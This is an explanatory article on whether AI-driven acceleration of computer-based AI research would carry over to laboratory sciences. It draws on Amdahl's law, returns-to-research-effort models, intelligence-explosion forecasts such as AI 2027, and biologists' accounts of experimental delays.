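# Computer-based AI research and laboratory science in forecasts of AI-driven acceleration

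## What sets the pace of research at a computer and at the bench

Research moves at very different speeds in different fields, largely because researchers test their ideas in different ways. In machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, a researcher tests an idea by running a program, while a cell biologist has to grow cells. In many forecasts of fast AI progress, AI speeds up AI research first, because its experiments run on computers, and chemistry, biology and materials science later, because theirs take place in laboratories. It remains an open question whether making AI research much faster with AI would also speed up the laboratory sciences.

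In compute-bound research, the experiments are computations, so the pace depends on thinking time and available chips. Laboratory-bound research moves at the pace of physical experiments, which involve growing cells, running reactions, and making and measuring samples.

### The research cycle

Projects at the computer and at the bench both repeat a cycle in which someone has an idea, designs a test, runs it, analyses the result and comes up with the next idea.

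*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) provides an unusually complete log of a machine-learning project in which an AI agent (a language model that can write code and use software tools) designed an image-recognition network with only occasional human intervention. On each turn the agent read its research log, proposed one change and wrote down why, edited the code, and submitted one training job to a shared computing cluster. When the job finished, the agent compared the new score with the best so far and kept the change or reversed it. The project ran some 150 jobs over about ten weeks. Among runs of five minutes or more, the median took about 2.5 hours and the longest about six days. Some other machine-learning experiments are far shorter. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) required coding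 agents to aim for runs of under ten minutes, with a hard stop at fifteen.

Even at a computer, a good deal of research time is spent waiting. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three commercial AI agents carried computer-science projects from idea to written paper. This took 4 to 13 hours depending on the agent, and most of that time went on experiments. None of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference, so these timings are for fairly weak research. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) timed AI research agents on five benchmarks. Waiting for training runs, together with submitting and grading results, took between 35% and 95% of the elapsed time.

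According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, nobody can tell without trying whether a gene from the plant *Arabidopsis* will make a working protein inside the bacterium *E. coli*. A biologist can think of this question as quickly as a programmer can think of one, but to test it she has to copy the gene, paste it into a loop of DNA and get the loop into living cells. Each step takes several hours to a day, and all three can take up to a week. She then has to wait for the cells to divide, which takes about 20 minutes for *E. coli* in good conditions and about a day for human cells. If the experiment fails, that doesn't necessarily mean the idea was wrong. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory needed six months to discover that a chemical leaching out of a rubber gasket was spoiling one of its projects.

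One experiment is a small part of a published study. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, asked eight senior biomedical researchers to each reconstruct a project they had led. The projects took an average of 72 months from conception to publication, and 73% of that time went on what the study classes as cognitive work. The study defines cognitive work broadly, counting only one of its nine research tasks, running the experiment, as physical. Time a manuscript spends with a journal therefore counts as cognitive, and publication was among the three longest tasks. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each round. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, adds that legal agreements between universities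 and approvals for access to protected genomic data take many months. AI that speeds up thinking does little to shorten these delays unless the institutions also change.

### Amdahl's law

There is a simple way to turn such shares into a limit. The computer designer Gene Amdahl put it forward in 1967 for programs that run on several processors, and it applies to any job with a part that speeds up and a part that does not. Let a share *f* of a project's time go *s* times faster. That share shrinks to *f/s*, the remainder 1 − *f* stays as it was, and the project as a whole speeds up by

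speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f/s*)

Suppose thinking, coding and writing take 60% of a project's time and experiments take 40%. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the whole project goes 2.17 times faster. A hundredfold gain brings that to 2.46, and an unlimited one to 2.5. Most of the benefit comes early, and further gains in intelligence add little. If those tasks take only 30% of the time, the limit is 1.43. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy guesses that the share is about 90% for pure mathematics, which allows a tenfold speed-up, and perhaps 30% for commercial aviation, which allows a speed-up of about 1.4 times.

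The timings from *VibeTraining-Bench* show that compute time also limits how much AI research can speed up. If training and grading took as long as before, an agent that did everything else instantly would have finished those runs 1.05 to 2.9 times as fast. A human project has more time to save, because human researchers think and code more slowly than these agents, but it would still take at least as long as its computation.

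Hebenstreit and colleagues use a version of the formula with three parts. Their hypothetical 36-month biomedical project consists of 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of laboratory work that could go faster, and 3 months of biological processes that could not. Making only the cognitive work 100 times faster shortens the project to 12.2 months, about a third of its original length. If the laboratory work also goes 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, including the 3 months of biological processes. The two speed-up factors come from the upper range of published reports, many of which cover single tasks under good conditions. Seven of the eight researchers thought that the factor of 25 for running experiments was too high.

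*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) notes that the law assumes a fixed split between the part that speeds up and the part that does not. That assumption fits research poorly, because the thinking decides which experiments happen. A chemist who finds the right catalyst on the fifth attempt instead of the twentieth has cut her bench time by three quarters, even though no reaction ran any faster. In the illustrative project where thinking takes 30% of the time, if better choices also halve the number of experiments, the part that stays falls from 0.7 to 0.35 of the original time, and the limit on the overall speedup rises from 1.43 to 2.86.

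Skill at choosing experiments can be measured. *TasteVal* (2026) gives an AI system 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip and 120 hours of elapsed time, has a separate agent write and run the code, and scores what the system achieves by deciding what to try. Better thinking can also make each experiment more productive. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a DNA-cloning procedure 79-fold, though this is the developer's own figure and measures efficiency, not time. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left such effects out of their estimates because nobody knows how large they could become. Amdahl's law therefore limits the speedup for a given set of experiments but doesn't show how many experiments are needed.

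### Fields compared

Fields also differ in what it takes to check an idea. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), contrasts a formal proof, which software can verify automatically, with a drought-resistant crop, which has to go through one or more growing seasons.

| Field | What counts as an experiment | How long it takes | Can many run at once? | How clear is the result? |
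|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | An attempted proof, which a person or a program checks | Milliseconds for some checks (Duraisamy); finding the proof can take years | Yes, if someone pays for the computing | Very clear where a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step |
| Machine learning | Training a model and testing it | Ten minutes to six days in the projects above | Yes, as far as the chips go | A clear score, though a gain on a small test may not hold on a large one |
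| Computational chemistry | A simulation of molecules or crystals | Depends on the size of the system and the accuracy; the accurate methods are costly | Yes, as far as the chips go | Clear as a calculation, but only an approximation of the real substance |
| Materials synthesis | Making a sample and measuring it | 2–6 hours for the heating step alone, or 10 minutes on one automated platform (Hebenstreit and colleagues) | Yes, within the limits of furnaces and instruments | Fairly clear once someone has established what the sample is |
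| Cell biology | Altering cells and measuring what they do | Up to a week to prepare the DNA, then the cells' own growth (McCarty) | Yes, in many dishes side by side | Often noisy and hard to repeat |
| Animal studies | Treating or altering animals and following them | As long as the animal takes to develop or the disease to progress; a lifespan for ageing | Yes, within the limits of cost and ethics approval | Often ambiguous |

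As an example of ambiguous results in animals, McCarty describes mice in which scientists had deleted a gene called *Akt1*. About 40% died as newborns, while the rest survived and appeared entirely normal.

The line between research at a computer and research at the bench is less sharp than the table makes it look. AI developers need chips to test their ideas, and can run short of them. Mathematics can also take a lot of computing power. Tomašev and colleagues point out that recent work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, took a large deployment of the most advanced AI models. A lot of natural science also already happens on computers. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) finds that, in nearly every discipline, a growing share of research that is both novel and influential relies on AI and supercomputers.

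The subject of a project is a poor guide to its bottleneck. The genomics system *SeqMaestro* (2026) analyses DNA and RNA sequences to produce biological hypotheses, and five of its six test projects ran unattended in 8 to 12 hours. The smaller projects spent about three quarters of their time waiting for a language model to respond, so a faster model would make them up to four times faster under Amdahl's law. By contrast, many of the machine-learning agents in *VibeTraining-Bench* spent most of their time waiting for experiments. A hypothesis about DNA may still need a laboratory to confirm it.

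### Why ten times the effort may not bring ten times the progress

Research often has diminishing returns because the easiest gains tend to come first. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, a single early change accounted for roughly 80% of the total accuracy gain on a small standard set of images, and the agent later tried dozens of ideas with little improvement. It began to improve again after the researchers made several changes, including giving it access to the scientific literature. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that in fields where progress gets harder as it accumulates, a burst of AI capability raises the pace of research more at first than it does later.

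How inputs combine also limits the pace of research. Two inputs are complements when a shortage of one limits what more of the other can do. A baker with ten ovens but flour for one loaf can bake only one loaf. Butter and oil are closer to substitutes, since a cook who runs out of one can often use the other. Thinking and experiments are complements if a biologist with a thousand good hypotheses still has to test them one by one. They become substitutes to the extent that a calculation can replace a test.

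Jones models research tasks as complements. In his central case, progress depends on the harmonic mean of the tasks, an average in which the slowest tasks count most. Amdahl's law has the same form. In support, he cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, whose estimate for the median field was close to his central case. But that study compared teams of different people, and nobody has yet shown that the same value holds when machines do part of the work. Jones also points out that his computer runs in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

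In one of Jones's examples, a third of a research budget goes on machines, which become infinitely productive. Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25 because in his model the laboratory also moves the freed money to the remaining tasks, which speeds up research by another factor of 1.5. A laboratory can get this extra gain where money can buy more of whatever is scarce, such as staff or microscopes.

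Serial time is the time taken by steps that must follow one another, and throughput is the number of experiments completed in a given period. Running more experiments at once raises throughput but doesn't shorten serial time, just as bread dough needs an hour to rise whether the baker makes one loaf or a hundred. The experiments in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification* (2024), a machine-learning paper, took 3,213 training runs and 120 days of chip time. They would take four months on one chip but about a day on 120 chips, as long as no run depended on the result of another. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent could not have saved time this way, because each of its experiments started from the outcome of the last. Safdar and Saadeldin chose that arrangement to be sure which change had caused which result.

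Laboratories can raise throughput too. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a robotic chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, when each would take an estimated half a day by hand. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* puts the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Serial time is harder to reduce, though it can sometimes be done. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes. Serial time is harder to shorten in crop breeding, where breeders can plant a thousand varieties in one spring but have to wait for the harvest before choosing which to cross next.

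## The case that AI research speeds up first and other sciences follow

The view that AI research speeds up first has two steps. AI developers automate their own research, and the far more capable systems this produces then do research in the other sciences. Nearly all of the modelling deals with the first step.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for this view. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research. Two other authors, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, both wrote earlier forecasts described below, so agreement between these sources counts for less than agreement between independent ones.

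### Why AI research would come first

AI research is mostly digital work, which is why an agent could carry out most of Safdar and Saadeldin's project. Success is also easy to measure, which helps developers train AI to do the work. Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding came from letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeeded, which requires a quick and reliable way to check answers. AI research allows many such checks, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the resulting model is better. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where progress might have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback.

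AI companies also have better data on their own workflows than anyone else does, and the expertise to interpret it. They have a strong motive to automate their research, since a company that did so would gain a large advantage over its rivals.

AI developers can also use better software in their research almost at once. If a developer finds a way to run its model with half the computing power, it can soon have twice as many copies doing research on the same chips. A better chip design has to wait for manufacturing and construction, which typically take years. Eth and Davidson built their argument on this difference in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Sceptics of runaway AI progress had often pointed to the time it takes to design and make chips. Eth and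 Davidson asked what would happen if the stock of chips stayed fixed and AI improved only the software. They call a self-reinforcing speed-up of this kind a software intelligence explosion.

### The feedback loop

As AI systems get better at AI research, they amount to a larger research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI alone can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading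 companies employ.

The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would devote all its capacity for running models to research, leaving none for customers. Even a small fraction of the estimated workforce would be very large by present standards.

Chan and colleagues argue that extra researchers would matter because progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked at a tenth of the speed. That prediction seems right, but it supports their conclusion less than it appears to, because when thinking and experiments are complements, removing researchers slows progress more than adding them speeds it up.

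### Returns to research effort

Each improvement in AI adds to the research workforce, but the discoveries that remain are harder to make. Economists summarise the balance between these effects as the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality here usually means efficiency, so it has tripled if this year's methods reach last year's performance with a third of the computing.

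The standard growth equation for software quality *A* and research effort *E* is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Beta (β) measures diminishing returns, so a higher value means advances get harder to find more quickly. Lambda (λ) measures how well research effort adds up when many researchers work at the same time. A value of 1 means no effort is lost, and a lower value means researchers duplicate or get in the way of each other's work. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, which means *r* is above 1, since *r* is λ divided by β.

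Suppose *r* is 1.5 and nothing is lost to parallel work, so that λ is 1 and β is 0.67. Each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.26, so the next doubling takes about 0.79 times as long. If the first takes six months, the next three take 4.8, 3.8 and 3.0 months. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take 26 months, and by then progress is ten times as fast as at the start. If *r* is 0.75 instead, each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the one before, and the same ten doublings take more than 17 years.

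Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models has recently doubled every six months. This estimate is a compromise between two measurements. The computing needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The cost of running a model of a given standard halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, though part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Efficiency in image recognition improved more slowly, doubling every 15 or 16 months.

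Chan and colleagues take their estimates of *r* from 2025 work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, with its lower end just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38, so the data are compatible with a loop that dies out.

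Ho and Whitfill are doubtful about these numbers. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, which misses ideas from outside the field. For example, modern language models use a design feature called residual connections that owes a great deal to work on computer vision. For output, they had only an average rate of improvement for each field. When they instead measured effort by OpenAI's staff numbers and computing budget, their inputs implied an *r* just under 1.

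Their equation may be a poor guide too. Economists designed it for whole economies that grow by a few percent a year, and it puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. Taken literally, it implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes. It also doesn't specify what happens when computing power stays fixed. Under one common assumption about how researchers and chips combine, Ho and Whitfill's estimates shrink by two thirds and all fall below 1.

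They prefer experiments to more analysis of old data. One would measure how much software progress comes from better training data and how much from better algorithms. Another would randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and compare how much each group discovers. They also want to know how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, but a full test would need a training run as large as the leading companies', which few organisations can afford.

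### A tenfold pace within 18 months

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, so after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. This would happen only "if *r* stayed at these levels and no other bottlenecks emerged".

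The value of 1.40 for λ is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill say that there is too little data to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio between them is more reliable. Keeping the same ratio but setting λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23, so the high λ has little effect on the result. The value of *r* matters more. With λ at 1, the tenfold pace arrives after about 14 months if *r* is 1.9 and after about three years if it is 1.2. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down whatever its initial pace.

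The calculation is cautious in that it begins at today's pace, even though full automation would add millions of researchers and might speed up progress immediately. Its data may be biased, because computing power grew rapidly over the years in which Ho and Whitfill measured software progress, and some apparent software gains may have depended on bigger computers. On the other hand, most estimates of *r* leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise it.

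Even with *r* above 1, other constraints could hold back AI research. Experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would matter. They conclude that a coherent path to an intelligence explosion exists and fits the evidence so far, which is a much weaker claim than a prediction that one will happen.

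### What the forecasts expect

AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary company that focuses on building AI to speed up its own research. At each stage, AI 2027 gives a multiplier for how much faster AI algorithms improve than they would if human researchers worked without AI. A multiplier of 10 means the company makes ten months of algorithmic progress in one month, including the time experiments take. The last two multipliers below come from AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement that explains the reasoning.

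| Date in the scenario | What the company's AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Writes code well under close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Outperforms the best human coders, faster and cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research, with some human judgement | 10 |
| August 2027 | Can do every intellectual task in AI research | 25 |
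| September 2027 | Is better at AI research than any human | 50 |
| November 2027 | Is vastly better at AI research than any human | 250 |
| December 2027 | Is much better than the best human at every intellectual task | 2,000 |

The early rows include large allowances for bottlenecks. In March 2027 the company has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast. That is close to what Amdahl's law would give if coding were one part of the job. By September, 300,000 AI researchers think at about 50 times human speed, but a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the multiplier to about 50. Total AI progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress, because about half of total progress normally comes from additional computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate.

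The later rows have much less evidence behind them. To date each milestone, the authors estimated how long humans would need to reach it by improving software without AI help, then shortened that time using the multipliers. They guessed that people would need 19 years to get from the August system to the November one, and another 95 years to reach the December one. Their 80% range for the 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to a million, so a forecast of weeks based on it is little more than a guess about magnitudes.

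The AI Futures Project did not claim much precision for its scenario. It wrote that the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower, and that 2027 was its single most likely year, with medians somewhat later. In July 2025 it moved its median for the coding milestone 18 months later. Its December update, *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did, in significant part because the group now expects AI to speed up AI research less before coding is fully automatic. This correction affects the first rows of the table, which can be tested soonest.

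Davidson and Houlden make a probabilistic forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This makes 900 times as much thinking available, and they expect software progress to become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They based this range on a simple economic model and surveys of AI researchers, one of which had only five respondents.

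What happens next depends on *r* and on how much more AI software can improve. After adjusting for limited computing power, they place *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They guess that AI software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before it reaches a practical limit. In the model, *r* falls to zero as software nears that limit, and progress stops.

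Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. They found a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years will. They count years of progress at the recent pace, with software and computing power each contributing half. Because the model holds computing power constant, three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress. They put the chance of anything faster than AI 2027's median scenario at about 20%. They say they have little faith in the specific numbers, least of all the estimate of the remaining room for improvement, because there is hardly any evidence about it.

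### How well the word "explosion" fits

In the example with *r* at 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into 29 months, at which point software quality would be infinite. Nobody in the field expects that to happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) asks where the infinity comes from and what remains of the argument without it.

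Ord answers that the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain went straight back into research. Real AI development goes in steps. A system helps to design its successor, somebody trains the successor, and only then does the improved system start work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, even one second, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so software quality stays finite, no matter how fast the gains per step grow. Software quality could reach infinity by a given date only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough. Steps that take a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, all fit within one year, but the total time for steps that take a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, eventually exceeds any fixed period.

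Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get that short. An AI system might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research. Improving the main training process takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades.

In the worked example, the fourth doubling takes three months and the fifth takes 2.4. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, the acceleration would stop at the fourth doubling, unless each run began to deliver more than one doubling. Developers could also avoid full retraining by improving an existing model, or shorten training with more efficient methods. Chan and colleagues mention both options and say it's unclear how far they can go.

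Ord finds the following course of events plausible. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the research loop, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually it levels off. The period in which the growth rate rises can fairly be called an "explosion", but the equations don't support the idea that growth, once it starts to accelerate, keeps accelerating until it reaches some ultimate limit. Observers also couldn't tell in advance how far the acceleration would go, because monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would fit both a runaway process and a much tamer one.

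The first step, a speed-up in AI research, would still be important and could do harm. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of AI progress every year without being an explosion in the mathematical sense.

### From better AI to faster science

The growth equations describe only AI software. They have no variables for cell cultures, crystals or clinical trials, so even a confident estimate of *r* can't be used to predict how fast chemistry will advance. They mostly measure efficiency, and Ord notes that they describe an efficiency explosion more than an intelligence explosion. Much more efficient AI isn't automatically better at everything. He gives the example of tasks for which no program can grade the answer, where AI systems trained by present methods might not do well even with unlimited computing power.

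Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion would produce systems that outperform human experts in most fields, and that people would then use these systems to develop new technologies. They write that this could "radically accelerate technological progress", bringing medical cures, and perhaps atom-by-atom manufacturing, years or decades sooner.

To link faster AI research to progress in other sciences, Davidson and Houlden assume that AI will keep gaining ability from each increase in efficiency at the rate it has in recent years. They start from AI that matches top experts in all parts of AI research, so several more years of progress would leave it well above human level in many fields. In their illustration, six years' worth of progress takes AI from 30,000 expert-level researchers, each thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million superhuman ones thinking at 120 times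 human speed. The illustration doesn't cover how many experiments could be run. In the biomedical project that Hebenstreit and colleagues modelled, making only the thinking 100 times faster still left a year of work.

AI 2027 depends more on the order of events. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. If both are severe, AI improves slightly, automates slightly more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the added output to improve again, in a cycle that takes decades. In the scenario, bottlenecks to AI progress slow research without stopping it, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. It can then help plan the factories. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests that AI could automate enough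 of the economy to survive without people as early as 2030, and that humans could start to colonise space at around the same time. An economy that could sustain AI without people would need machines that mine, build and repair without human help, within about three years of superintelligence.

This is the strongest version of the argument because it doesn't depend on laboratories speeding up under today's scientists. A superhuman chemist might need far fewer experiments than a human one, or design equipment that runs them much faster. The size of these gains depends on chemistry and engineering, and can't be worked out from a forecast of AI software.

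AI research is expected to speed up first because its work is digital, its results are quick to check and its improvements can go back into use without waiting for a factory. Laboratory science mostly lacks those advantages, which makes it harder to defend the claim that other sciences will follow. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem: "Even generally superhuman AI systems may not significantly accelerate technological progress". They reason that it takes time to run scientific experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation. In their example, AI could speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to manufacture, distribute and administer it.

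## The case that physical experiments hold other sciences to a slower pace

People who think physical experiments will hold back the laboratory sciences disagree about how much. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has worked in biology and neuroscience, predicted in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could make biology advance about ten times as fast. Other writers expect today's AI to speed up science very little, and two of them think it could slow science down.

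### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei's forecast covers the five to ten years after what he calls powerful AI arrives, whenever that is. He assumes this AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including controlling laboratory robots and telling human technicians which experiments to run. He also assumes that millions of copies work at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

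In economics, the marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests treating intelligence as an input too, and asking how much and how soon being smarter would help with each task.

He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system. The outside world limits the pace of research, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Data can be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them, so a superintelligent physicist might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are too complex to predict. When three bodies orbit one another under gravity, small measurement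 errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts. Finally, the laws of physics set absolute limits, for example on how densely a chip can hold transistors and still work reliably.

The main obstacles in biology are slow experiments, poor data and complexity, and each makes the others worse. Biologists have huge amounts of data, but little of it isolates one effect from the thousands of other processes in a cell. Amodei gives an example from his work on proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins. The measurements often did not show which type of cell a protein came from, or which part of the cell. A smarter analyst could not recover that information from the same data, so somebody has to run a better experiment.

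For this reason, many biologists doubt that AI can do much for their field. Amodei answers that they picture AI as a tool for analysing data, while he means a system that does the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments and inventing new ways to measure. He expects such a system to be held back by these limits at first and to gradually find ways around them, though never all of them. For example, it might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals.

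### Why ten times and not a hundred

Amodei bases his estimate on a small number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year, which he thinks arguably account for more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools, such as genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope, and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Many came from small projects that attracted little interest at first. Some could have come much earlier. By his account, scientists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He also thinks that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.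 At ten times the current rate, the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress would take 5 to 10 years.

He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some facts about nature can't be deduced and take several rounds of experiments to learn. To fit into one year, animal studies and new instruments would all have to work the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast. Both positions can be right if experiments limit how soon discoveries arrive much more than how many can be pursued at once. If each discovery took four year-long rounds of experiments, none could arrive in the first three years, but a thousand could arrive in the fourth. He estimates that clinical trials would add about another year for each drug, if the drug works very well.

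Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess, and the history of CRISPR supports it less well than he suggests. Researchers first noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but experiments did not confirm that bacteria use them as an immune system until 2007, and gene editing followed about five years later. Researchers spent much of those 25 years finding out what the sequences did, which required laboratory work.

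The overall speedup also depends on the rest of biology. If the major discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times as often, while the rest continues at its old rate, biology as a whole goes 5.5 times as fast. Amodei expects the rest mostly to follow from the major discoveries. But researchers following up a new tool must use it in thousands of ordinary experiments, and he gives much less evidence that those would speed up tenfold.

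Some people think Amodei's estimate is too low. In the thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI, a commenter objects that he seems to assume AI will stay slightly above the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei does expect AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will soon limit what the better AI can do. He accepts much of the case for fast AI research but doubts that laboratory science would speed up as much.

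In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a later essay mainly about the risks of AI, Amodei writes that AI may be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. He also repeats his definition of powerful AI, including the warning that the response time of the physical world may limit it.

### Waiting times in biology

The biologist Ran Blekhman, writing in 2026, expects much less from the AI tools that scientists use now. These tools search the literature, propose hypotheses and analyse data, but in most projects the time goes to waiting for other things. Researchers may breed mice for many months to get the right genes, and for some diseases they must then wait for the mice to grow old before taking a first useful measurement. Samples have to travel to a sequencing centre and queue there. Reagents (the chemicals an experiment uses up) and specialised instruments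 take time to arrive. Researchers have to repeat experiments that fail. Before any of this begins, a successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months.

Blekhman gives the example of a project in which reading and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time, so doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The 5% is an illustration, not a measurement. Hebenstreit and colleagues found a much higher share for cognitive work, 73%, because they counted many more tasks. How much AI can speed up biology depends heavily on how many of those tasks it can take over.

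Blekhman expects AI to transform science eventually, once universities, funders and journals have reorganised their work. He compares AI to office computers, which companies bought in large numbers in the 1980s with no visible effect on productivity. The gains arrived more than a decade later, after companies had reorganised how they worked.

### Cheap ideas and slow tests

Google DeepMind, which builds AI for scientists, makes a similar argument in *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a July essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. The essay starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by conjectures and refutations. According to the essay, AI agents have made conjectures plentiful and cheap, but refutations are still slow and expensive because they remain "physical and institutional".

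Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve generates many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them by computer, and uses the best ones to produce the next generation. The computer can test whether a new algorithm is faster, but if the goal is a new catalyst, a chemist still has to make and measure the top candidates. Google DeepMind thinks that in most fields the gap between proposing ideas and testing them is widening. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in shared facilities, and many more hypotheses will lengthen the queues. Automated laboratories may help, but they are expensive, still at an early stage, and suited to only some fields, and they cannot speed up the natural processes being studied.

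The essay's account of experimental delays is somewhat more credible because Google DeepMind would benefit from the opposite claim, that its tools alone make science fast. But the company also has an interest in reporting delays, because it is investing in automated laboratories and the essay recommends that governments fund more experimental facilities and scientists' access to AI agents. The essay relies on the judgement of the company's staff rather than a survey of laboratories, so it is better evidence of what AI developers believe than of how long the queues for experiments have become.

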